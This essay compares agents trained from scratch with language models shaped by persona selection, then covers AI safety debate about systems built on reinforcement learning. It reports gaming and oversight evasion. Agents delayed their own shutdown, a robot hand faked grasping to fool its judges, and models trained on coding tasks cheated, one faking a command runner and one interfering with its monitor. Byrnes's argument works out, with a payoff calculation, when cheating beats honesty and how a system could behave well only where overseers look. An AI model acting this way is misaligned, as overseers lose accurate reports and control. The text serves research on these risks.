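An agent that cooperates well during training may only have adapted to the partners it trained with. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests for this by keeping the game the same and changing the other players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built 21 games for two to 16 players and more than 80 test scenarios. They trained a group of agents on each game for a billion steps, then mixed those agents with unfamiliar players. They made the unfamiliar players by training other agents with special rewards. In one game, such a player cleans a polluted river only if others are cleaning it too.

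Some groups were *prosocial*, meaning that they shared all rewards during training. One test was a version of the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag gives a high reward only if others join in, while hunting a hare is safe. Two types of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random play when playing with strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, and players who didn't cooperate exploited them. Their behavior, like that of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, had always worked in training, so nothing there taught them to check whether the other player was cooperating.

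Sharing rewards still had advantages. In Clean Up, berries grow only if someone cleans the river, but cleaning earns the cleaner nothing. Only prosocial agents learned to play this game significantly better than random. Unfamiliar players also earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. The habit of benefiting others therefore carried over to strangers, but the agents could not tell when strangers would return the benefit. Leibo and colleagues conclude that doing well in Melting Pot will probably require agents that can switch between selfish and prosocial behavior.

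A different test filled every position with copies of one agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents that did well with their training partners did badly with copies of themselves, because some had learned specialized roles and relied on others to fill the other roles.

Melting Pot gives agents unlimited practice in the game itself. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this is deliberate, so that a low score reflects trouble with other players rather than with the surroundings. A high score therefore wouldn't show that an agent cooperates in other games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that tested language-model agents in new settings and with unfamiliar partners at the same time. It reports both promise and limitations, so pretraining on human text doesn't guarantee reliable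 cooperation either.

### Private conventions in a shared kitchen

Agents can also fail with partners who share their goal. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two players fetch onions, cook soup and deliver it for a shared reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) compared agents trained with copies of themselves to agents trained with a network that imitates human players. Agents in the first group did very well with each other but significantly worse with the imitation network than agents in the second group did. Experiments with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The second group did better mainly because its agents adapted to what their partner was doing.

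There are often several equally good ways to cooperate. If two cooks have to circle a counter, they can both go clockwise or both go counterclockwise. Self-play settles on one direction, and the reward gives the agents no reason to learn the other. If two agents that never trained together each follow one of the directions at random, they will clash half the time, even though each plays perfectly with a copy of itself.

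One remedy is to train agents with partners that follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested such an agent, CoMeDi, with 25 people. It was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). When the conventions called for different moves, the convention learned through ordinary self-play best matched the players' behavior only half the time.

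Training with partners who follow different conventions may not prepare an agent for a partner who wants something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen game where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained on the game's reward makes onion soup. An agent trained with a varied group of these partners ruined the soup of a person who wanted to cook with tomatoes. It had learned many ways to help someone make onion soup, but not a general habit of helping.

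### Diplomacy with and without human games

Self-trained agents play Go and chess superbly against people but have trouble cooperating with them in a simulated kitchen. The difference is that Go and chess have two players with opposite interests. If self-play finds the best strategy for such a game, and the game is balanced, that strategy can't lose on average against any opponent, however unfamiliar. (KataGo's losses show that real programs only approximate this ideal.) No such guarantee exists when players can gain by working together.

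In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and no one can get far without help from rivals who may betray them. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent named DORA without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, it played very differently from agents trained on human games. One such agent lost badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than average against six such agents.

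DORA easily beat outsiders in games where the other players were copies of itself, so it hadn't learned to play badly. It had learned one stable way for seven players to behave, and people use a different one. The same would be true of language. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that agents that learn to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

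The agents in that study, called Diplodocus, improve through self-play but pay a penalty for straying from human play. If h(a) is the probability that a network trained on human games gives to move a, and Q(a) is the move's estimated value, the agent plays it with a probability proportional to

h(a) · exp(Q(a) / β).

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the agent estimates that the rarer move is worth 0.2 more. The agent plays the rarer move about 45% of the time when β, which controls how closely it follows human habits, is 0.1, and about 12% of the time when β is 1. As β approaches zero, it ignores human habits altogether. In a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

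In Go, human games gave no lasting advantage, and in StarCraft II and Minecraft they mainly helped agents through the early stages. In Diplomacy, agents also learn from human games which of many workable conventions the other players follow, and they cannot learn this from self-play. Diplodocus therefore succeeds with unfamiliar players partly because it has learned how this particular group of players behaves.

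### One partner, many kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that trained only with copies of themselves, but across a wide range of generated tasks instead of in a single simulated kitchen. Without further practice, they cooperated with unfamiliar agents and with people in kitchens they hadn't trained in. This challenges the conclusion, which most researchers held until recently, that self-play alone couldn't produce agents that cooperate well with partners they haven't met.

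Surprisingly, varying the kitchen also helps agents cooperate with a new partner. This is probably because a private convention, such as always circling one counter clockwise, works only in the kitchen where it arose. A habit that works in thousands of layouts, such as noticing what the other cook is doing and taking on the next job, depends less on who the partner is. CoinRun agents learned general skills for a similar reason once they had too many levels to memorize.

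*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. In a test where 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in random order, the combined method did better than the earlier ones, including CoMeDi and training on varied kitchens alone.

This is the best evidence from these experiments that an agent trained from scratch can learn a general habit, because the habit held up when both the place and the partner changed. But the two cooks always earn the same reward, and skill at adapting to a willing partner would not protect the agent from the players in Melting Pot who exploited cooperation.

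## Is there anything like persona selection in these agents?

The two simulated cooks learned a habit that held up with new partners in new kitchens. A character is a set of habits that go together, so a reader who learns that someone in a novel cheats at cards will expect that person to lie as well. According to the persona selection model, a language model learns many such characters from text, and post-training picks out and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues point out that a network that learned chess or Go from random weights has no such characters to draw on, and they call its agency "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and AI researchers use the word for a system whose aims may be nothing like a person's.

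This is true by definition if a persona has to come from text about people. But an agent might still build something with the same structure out of its own experience. Four tests would reveal it:

- *Repertoire*: before the further training starts, the network can already produce many distinct behaviors.
- *Selection*: a little experience is enough to make one of them the usual behavior.
- *Linked traits*: when training changes one trait, other traits that nobody trained change with it.
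- *Shared representations*: the same features inside the network control the trait in all these situations.

GPT-4o's behavior after fine-tuning on insecure code meets all four criteria at least partly. The model could already write malicious text, 6,000 training examples brought this out, the malice spread far beyond code, and changing one internal feature increased or decreased it. Linked traits are the most informative of the four criteria, because something can have a repertoire and be easy to switch without having a character. A radio, for example, has many stations, and a small turn of the dial selects one.

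### Could the persona selection model explain any result?

The comparison is only useful if the persona selection model is right about language models, and people dispute that. In an online discussion, one critic argued that the model could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from programmers who know little about security and mean no harm. If GPT-4o had stayed benign after training on insecure code, the critic said, supporters of the model could have pointed to those programmers and claimed a success. The critic wanted predictions made before the results were known.

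One of the model's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, estimating that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that lets every user of a computer read and change a file. The author also argued that the rarity of malicious programmers doesn't matter, because the prediction is only that malice becomes more common than it was in the original model.

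Both have a point if, as in the earlier calculation, each security hole multiplies the odds of malice by ten. If one programmer in a thousand is malicious, one hole raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%. Malice is still unlikely, as the critic says, but it is about ten times as likely as before, as the author says. After thousands of examples, the result depends on how much each one counts as separate evidence, which the persona selection model doesn't specify. The model therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

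The other example is harder to explain both ways, as the critic accepted. Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. Experiments that change the pretraining text, such as those by Tice and colleagues, come closer to what the critic asked for, because the persona selection model predicts in advance which way the answers should move.

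Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona selection model is. In one experiment, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will solve a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pretrained network it was built from gave the two outcomes about equal odds in most versions of the test. Claude's preference therefore affected text outside the Assistant character's own lines. The Assistant's traits may influence everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues say the evidence doesn't settle which. They also warn that the internal features researchers find easiest to interpret may be the ones left over from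 pretraining, which would make the case for personas look stronger than it is.

### One network, billions of tasks

Researchers train an agent on an enormous variety of tasks to give it a large repertoire without human data. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world built for this. An XLand task combines a layout of terrain and objects, a game that sets a goal for each player, and sometimes other players, whose goals may match or conflict with the agent's.

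DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that the agent may have to discover (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together, and a purple cube appears. The agent, AdA, has a first-person view and receives a description of its goal, but it often has to find out by trial and error which objects combine and which combinations lead to a dead end. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. For the first four billion steps, it also learned from a smaller network that had trained from scratch.

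AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory doesn't, so AdA can use what it discovered earlier. The weights stay fixed during the tests, so any improvement from one attempt to the next comes from memory, much as a language model's reply depends on the conversation so far.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks left out of training. It had trained with at most six attempts per task, yet it was still improving when given 13, which together take less than nine minutes. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA could not solve one task that people could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA's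 ability to adapt seems to be limited by its training tasks.

AdA adapts within minutes to new layouts and unknown rules. Each task specifies the goal, so AdA doesn't have to infer it.

### Why training on many tasks resembles Bayesian inference

Suppose an agent faces two levers. At the start of each episode, a coin flip decides which lever pays out 80% of the time, and the other pays out 20% of the time. The agent pulls the left lever and gets a reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the left lever is the better one is now

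(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

One rewarded pull has moved the belief from 50% to 80%. A second rewarded pull on the left would move it to about 94%, while an unrewarded one would return it to 50%.

Nobody has to program this rule into the network. In 1,000 training episodes where it pulls the left lever first, the left lever is the better one in about 500, and 400 of those pulls pay out. In the other 500, only 100 pay out. So 500 episodes begin with a rewarded pull on the left, and the left lever is the better one in 400 of them, or 80%. The network has received the same inputs in all 500, so it has to respond to them in the same way. Another pull on the left will pay out in 68% of them and a pull on the right in 32%. Training therefore rewards the network for acting as if it correctly believed that the left lever was 80% likely to be the better one.

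The same holds for any collection of tasks. If h is what the agent has experienced so far in an episode, the best next action a is the one that maximizes

Σ P(m | h) · G(m, a),

where the sum covers every task m in the training mix, P(m | h) is the probability of that task given the experience, and G(m, a) is the return to expect in task m after that action. Ghosh and colleagues wanted agents to maximize an average of this kind when they meet unfamiliar levels. An agent with memory that trains on many similar tasks learns to do this within each episode.

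Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how closely trained networks come to this ideal on 14 kinds of task simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behavior. Ten involved predicting the next observation, and four involved choosing between two levers with unknown payouts. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the ideal, and networks with different starting weights converged on it.

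Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories with what the ideal strategy remembers. When the two levers' payouts are unrelated, that strategy only needs to count how often each lever has and hasn't paid out. They trained one network to translate these counts into the trained agent's memory and another to translate in the opposite direction. The agent could continue from the translated memory and make similar choices. The memories themselves are weaker evidence, since by one measure they were often no closer to the ideal than those of untrained networks.

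The claim that AdA does something similar is an extrapolation, because nobody can calculate the ideal strategy for XLand. But AdA's behavior is consistent with that claim, because it tries combinations of objects, settles on one that works and then repeats it more efficiently.

Each payout from the left lever multiplies the odds in its favor by four, just as each security hole multiplied the odds of malice in the earlier calculation. But the lever agent infers what kind of situation it is in, while the language model, on the persona account, infers what kind of character it is playing.

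Inference of this kind also covers only the possibilities that occurred in training. If both levers now give a reward 20% of the time, an agent that always trained with one good lever will keep switching between them, because it never learned to conclude that both are bad. The ideal strategy doesn't include anything like a temperament either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that an agent trained to this ideal is indifferent to risk, so it values a certain 1 point and an even chance of 2 points equally. Such an agent also treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. In simple decision experiments, altered training procedures made agents sensitive to both risk and missing knowledge. Designers can therefore add caution, but it doesn't come automatically with the ability to adapt.

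### When a little training is enough

AdA adapts through memory, whereas post-training changes a language model's weights. *Kinetix* allows a closer comparison. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles and trained agents from random weights on them. In every puzzle, the agent controls motors and thrusters and has to bring a green shape into contact with a blue one without letting it touch anything red. Random generation produces many puzzles that are trivial or impossible, so the algorithm trains mostly on those with a high value of

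p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the puzzle. This is zero for puzzles that the agent always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time.

After five billion training steps, Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 74 hand-built levels, including simplified versions of well-known robot tasks. With no further training, the agents solved most of the small levels but fewer of the larger ones. To find out what one of these agents had learned about movement, they put a controllable body in the middle of a level and a target above it, out of reach, so the best the agent could do was move directly below the target. It did this well with a car and with a body driven by thrusters, somewhat worse with a snake, and worse still with random bodies made of three shapes.

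Next, they continued training the general agent on individual levels from the largest set and compared it with agents that started each level from random weights. The general agent usually learned faster. It couldn't initially solve two levels with walking and hopping robots, but it became competent on both, while the new agents did not do so consistently. On one level with large obstacles, it learned more slowly than a new agent.

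The best example of selection is a level in which a car has to jump a gap. The car must first back away from the target to build up speed, but the agent loses reward as the car moves away. Agents trained on this level from random weights never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent had never seen the level, but it solved it about 5% of the time. At that rate, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so training has successes to reinforce. After a small amount of further training, the agent solved the level reliably.

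This is close to what post-training does when it makes an existing but uncommon behavior the usual one. Matthews and colleagues stress, however, that such cases are exceptions, which they found on only two of the 74 levels. On most levels, the further training probably improved and combined skills instead of bringing out one that was already complete. The agent also needed five billion steps of earlier training, so this approach reduces total training only if many later tasks can build on those steps.

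### Skills and gaits on demand

Some methods build a repertoire deliberately. In *skill discovery*, an agent learns to behave in many different ways without any reward from the environment. In 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number z, say from 1 to 50, and gives it to the policy. A second network tries to guess z from the situations that the agent reaches, and the agent earns

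log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the second network gives to the right number in situation s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it, here 1/50. If the second network can only guess blindly, the reward is zero. If it is certain and correct, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9. Each number therefore comes to stand for a recognizable way of behaving. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump like this, and in some standard tasks one of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received its reward.

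A designer who wants one of 50 skills can try each in turn and keep the best, which takes 50 trials if one trial per skill is enough. This makes selection easy, but the method rewards the skills only for being distinguishable and doesn't otherwise link them to one another.

A walking robot can have a repertoire of movement styles that a person controls directly. In *Walk These Ways* (2022), Gabriel Margolis and Pulkit Agrawal trained one network to move a four-legged robot on flat ground in simulation. The network received commands for speed and style of movement, such as which legs move together, how high to hold the body and how far to lift the feet. Without further training, an operator could make the real robot trot, bound or hop, and could adjust its style when the ground changed, for example by making it lift its feet higher on stairs.

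The method takes advantage of the problem behind goal misgeneralization. Many styles of walking earn about the same reward on flat ground, and ordinary training settles on one of them, which may fail on stairs. Margolis and Agrawal had the network learn a family of styles so that an operator could choose among them later. The commands also work separately, so raising the robot's body doesn't make it slower or more careful near people, which one might expect if the commands adjusted a character.

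### What the same internal features control

Mini and colleagues' maze network is the nearest match to the experiments that turned GPT-4o's misbehavior up and down. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes separate, correctly predicted its choice in 82% of cases. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for walking distance. The network therefore has a few destinations it heads for, and it is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese looks close.

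About halfway through the network, the picture of the maze has become 128 grids of numbers, each 16 squares wide. In 11 of these grids, high values mark the position of the cheese. To check that these 11 grids affect behavior, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decisive junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

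When they then raised one of the network's 32,768 values at that stage, the agent often went past the real cheese to the part of the maze that value corresponds to. The edit didn't work for every location and was less effective far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Raising values in all 11 grids worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

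They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many cases had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference had no effect. The persona feature in GPT-4o changed how the model treated people on many subjects, whereas the cheese grids seem to represent a fact about the maze. Editing them changes where the network locates the cheese, but it is less clear whether it also changes how strongly the network is drawn to cheese.

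A similar edit increased the agent's tendency to go to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues applied this edit and the cheese subtraction together, each had its usual effect. In this small case, at least, the two tendencies were separate enough to adjust independently.

AlphaZero's network has a much richer set of internal features, some of which people can recognize. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted simple formulas to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. The formulas predicted many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the input board position, which means the network computes something related to those concepts. However, they recovered the concepts only incompletely. Unlike Mini and colleagues with the maze agent, McGrath and colleagues didn't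 edit the features to see whether the agent's moves changed, so their results show only correlation.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of positions from these human concepts, and treated the weight on each concept as a rough measure of playing style. Early in training, the evaluation depended mainly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and freedom of movement became important only later. Playing style is the closest thing a chess program has to a temperament, but self-play seems to refine one style instead of storing many. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

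Some of AlphaZero's knowledge does not match human ideas. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that its games contain features that human games lack. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network, confirmed that another AI agent could learn from them, and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and use them. Marks and colleagues' description of such agents as alien therefore seems partly right for AlphaZero, although a strong player would recognize much of what its network computes about a chess position.

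### An experiment on linked traits

None of these projects trained an agent to change one habit and then checked whether unrelated habits had changed. The closest results are side effects of further training. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, training on a cross lowered the value of rings, and Nijjer's agent lost its skill at one game while practicing another. Neither effect is persona-like, because the two shapes compete for the same choice and Nijjer's agent only lost a skill. A persona-like change would leave the agent's skills intact and change its behavior coherently across several areas.

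An experiment could test this with agents trained from scratch. Suppose an agent trains on many generated tasks in houses with fragile vases, narrow corridors and other players. Each house has rules that determine what earns points, and the agent has to work them out from its rewards. In some houses, the agent earns points for walking around the vases, and in others for rushing straight through them. In some, it also earns points for letting other players pass in the corridors, and in others for pushing ahead.

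The researchers would train two versions of the agent. In the linked version, the house rules go together 90% of the time, so a house that rewards care with vases usually rewards courtesy too. In the unlinked version, a separate coin flip decides each rule. Both agents would then train briefly in houses with vases but no other players, where only smashing through the vases earns points. Finally, the researchers would put them in corridors with other players and give no reward.

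If the agents use what they learned about the rules, the first should become ruder in corridors. Once further training makes it sure that smashing vases is rewarded, the probability that courtesy is also rewarded drops from 50% to 10%. For the unlinked agent, that probability stays at 50%, so its behavior there should hardly change.

Three additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- A new network would receive only the further training, to show what that stage does without any earlier experience.
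- Some of the houses would have a sign that, in the first stage, always meant that the vases there were worthless. Smashing worthless vases says nothing about the other rules, so the sign should prevent rudeness from spreading, as a request for insecure code for teaching purposes prevented malice from spreading in GPT-4o.
- The researchers would look for internal features that change in both the vase rooms and the corridors, and edit them to see whether both habits change together.

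They would also need to check that the rude agent still lets others pass when it is rewarded for doing so. If it doesn't, the further training may only have damaged that skill. If the change spread only in the linked agent, that would suggest that traits can become related through any training experience in which they occur together. If neither agent's conduct changed, the effect in language models might depend on something else about text or pretraining.

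### A stock of skills and a cast of characters

The table sets out how agents trained from scratch do on each test.

| Test | Result | Best evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | Passed, for skills | AdA, the Kinetix agents, robots with several gaits | The behaviors are ways of doing a task, usually with a goal supplied from outside |
| Selection | Passed, within the range of the training tasks | AdA's improvement within minutes, the car that jumps a gap | The clearest case with changed weights occurred on two of 74 levels |
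| Linked traits | Unknown | None of the agents discussed here had a suitable test | The nearest results show competition between goals or lost skills |
| Shared representations | Partly passed | The edited maze network, human concepts in AlphaZero | The known features describe the maze or the board and not a way of behaving |

These agents have a repertoire of behaviors and can select from it quickly, but its contents differ from those of a language model's repertoire. Text is written by people and describes people, and a person's traits occur together. Someone who is cruel in one paragraph is likely to be cruel in the next, even on a different subject. A network predicts text better if it learns such connections, so training encourages it to link insecure code, contempt and bad advice without anyone choosing those links.

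Algorithms generate the tasks in XLand and Kinetix by combining parts more or less at random. An agent can't infer how steep the ground is or what its next goal will be from whether two objects vanish when they touch. It can learn a lot about its current task from one reward, but it has little reason to connect its behavior in that task with its behavior in others. A character also has its own goals, whereas AdA receives its goal as part of the input and every Kinetix level has the same goal.

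Task generators can still create unintended correlations between task features. If the tasks that pit the agent against another player also happen to be the ones that reward hoarding objects, the agent could learn to hoard whenever it meets a rival. With billions of generated tasks, a designer might not notice this until further training on one behavior, competing or hoarding, changed the other.

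## What would follow if highly capable systems were trained from scratch?

A system trained from scratch might become very capable without learning the human characters that a language model picks up from text. This is a practical question because two new companies want to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience, though only one has ruled out human data.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

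David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses people in every meaningful way. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors at Sequoia Capital, describes a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining, imitation or human data.

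The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it announced six "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar relied on human games, so the team has seen how much human data can help.

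Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

Oak Lab only partly fits the definition of "from scratch". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says that any amount of pretraining is fine and that the mistake is to stop a model learning afterwards. But he wants to train new networks from random weights, because Oak Lab's algorithms also have to learn *how* to learn. Each weight gets its own learning speed, so most weights barely change when the agent encounters a new example. The algorithms also keep adding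 new random units, as in the continual backpropagation that kept the simulated ant walking.

For such an agent, shaping would never end, and a habit learned before release could later fade or change. Sutton says his biggest ambition is a mind that keeps itself coherent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". He and Javed are discussing the agent's knowledge there, and they don't explain how they would choose its rewards.

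### Is ruthlessness the default?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies AI designs modeled on the brain, argued in February 2026 that systems built mainly on reinforcement learning and planning would be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. By "ruthless" he means indifferent to other people's welfare except where it affects the system's own goals. His argument has four premises:

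1. An AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science isn't choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work.
2. Only two known methods could explain this. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions achieve an objective, as reinforcement learning and planning do.
3. Imitation alone can't take a system far beyond what people already know.
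4. Searching for whatever achieves an objective produces ruthless behavior by default.

Critics mostly accept the first premise. One critic challenged the second by proposing to let a language model think for a long time, train the next version on its conclusions, and repeat. Byrnes replied that each version would also learn the previous one's mistakes and build on them. The critic answered that a cleverer version might notice errors that the last one had missed. Nobody has settled this by experiment, and the answer probably depends on whether the model has an independent way to check its conclusions. A computer can often check a mathematical proof, but there is no such test for a business strategy.

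For the third premise, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People left alone for that long invented writing, science and industry. He thinks today's language models would not, because they can imitate someone who knows a subject but haven't learned how people develop a new one. A critic objected that a good enough imitator of people would copy this process too. Byrnes admits that the discussion is about a hypothetical system with unspecified details. The two methods are also getting harder to distinguish, because developers now give language models a lot of reinforcement learning.

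The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Byrnes argues that a powerful search turns an objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" into "make it as probable as possible that the human is happy". Forcibly drugging the person would then count as a solution. Similarly, a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught lying.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time if it is honest and 80% of the time if it cheats. Success earns 1 point and getting caught costs it 2. If q is the probability of getting caught, cheating earns 0.8 − 2q on average and honesty earns 0.5, so cheating earns more whenever q is below 15%. One critic pointed out that with frequent checks and high penalties, an agent might do better by following the rules than by looking for safe chances to break them. Byrnes answered that a very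 capable system could work out what its overseers would look for in each situation and behave well only there. In the calculation, q would then vary by situation, and the agent would learn to recognize where it is below 15%.

People are the most obvious counterexample, since they plan and pursue goals and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this but says that evolution gave people social instincts, which he thinks of as an unusual reward built into the brain. He thinks designers could probably do something similar, but he doesn't think anyone knows how yet. A critic suggested that the details matter less, because people evolved under pressure to seem like good allies and similar pressure on AI systems might work too. Byrnes replied that evolution could change the brain's reward over many generations, while in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer writes the reward and training doesn't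 alter it.

Another critic noted that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, wouldn't have given up a pawn to save humanity, but also wouldn't have bribed a judge, because it evaluated only chess positions. Byrnes agrees that narrow systems can be safe in this way. He is concerned about systems whose work requires them to understand people and institutions, because bribery would be an option for them.

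The agents trained from scratch give the fourth premise some support. With ordinary rewards, the SafeLife agents damaged patterns that earned them nothing, and the coin-collecting agents delayed their own shutdown. In both cases the agent disregarded what its reward left out, or treated it as a means to reward. But these agents couldn't have shown deception, because their environments contained no one to deceive.

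Agents that showed goal misgeneralization, such as the CoinRun agent, pursued something other than their objective, whereas Byrnes describes a system that pursues its objective by any means. A system trained from scratch might therefore pursue its reward less single-mindedly than Byrnes expects, without being any kinder. A designer who wrote a reward for kindness would still have to check that the agent had learned kindness and not something that correlated with it in training.

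### Silver and Sutton's answer

Silver and Sutton discussed safety in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay they published in April 2025, before either company existed. They argue that agents should learn from rewards based on measurable effects in the world, and that users should be able to adjust those rewards. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a reward. The network would be trained on the user's satisfaction. The agent would then learn from many measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would correct how the network turns them into a reward.

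They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into paperclips. In their version, people would show concern long before that, and the reward would change in response. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

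The backflip experiment supports the idea that a little feedback can direct a lot of learning. GPT-4's feedback also helped most of the maze agents, but not the one whose cheese had always been in the same corner, because feedback corrects only the errors that show up in what the judge sees.

Human judges can also be fooled. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The system learned this by trial and error and had no information that anyone was watching. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual markers that made depth easier to judge. This is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind, and it worked because the mistake was harmless and easy to spot.

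The timing of a correction also matters. In the version of Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping game where an empty grid stayed empty, the agent had no reason to hold back until it was too late. A new reward may leave old preferences in place, as it did in Brown and Young's agents. If the same is true of larger systems, a user who changes the reward will see the new behavior in situations that come up in training but may still see the old behavior elsewhere.

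Silver gives another answer in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). He says that developing the technology in simulations will help because people can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Researchers can learn from this, as they did when they used Melting Pot to find cooperative agents that were easy to exploit. But ordinary games gave little hint of KataGo's weakness to ring attacks. A simulation shows how an agent behaves only in the situations it includes, and an agent that recognized the simulation could behave differently outside it.

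### Language models with more and more reinforcement learning

Most developers are taking a middle course, starting with a pretrained language model and giving it ever more reinforcement learning, much of it on coding and other tasks that a computer can grade. The effect on the model's character is hard to predict, because this training rewards success without describing a kind of person for the model to be.

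In 2026, a small team of researchers tested what happens when such training rewards cheating. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning on many coding tasks with loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. Nobody told the models about the loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. In one set of tasks, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

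The cheating carried over to new tasks, though unevenly. In one, the researchers expected the model to use more processors than allowed, but it mostly did the long calculations before the timer started. On other tasks that seemed easy to exploit, the models tried one idea and gave up.

But the models did not become broadly misaligned. In six tests of behavior such as sabotage and helping malicious users, both scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a system monitoring it, as it had before training. The researchers then continued the training with instructions telling the models that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. The models kept cheating, and their scores on the misalignment tests still didn't change.

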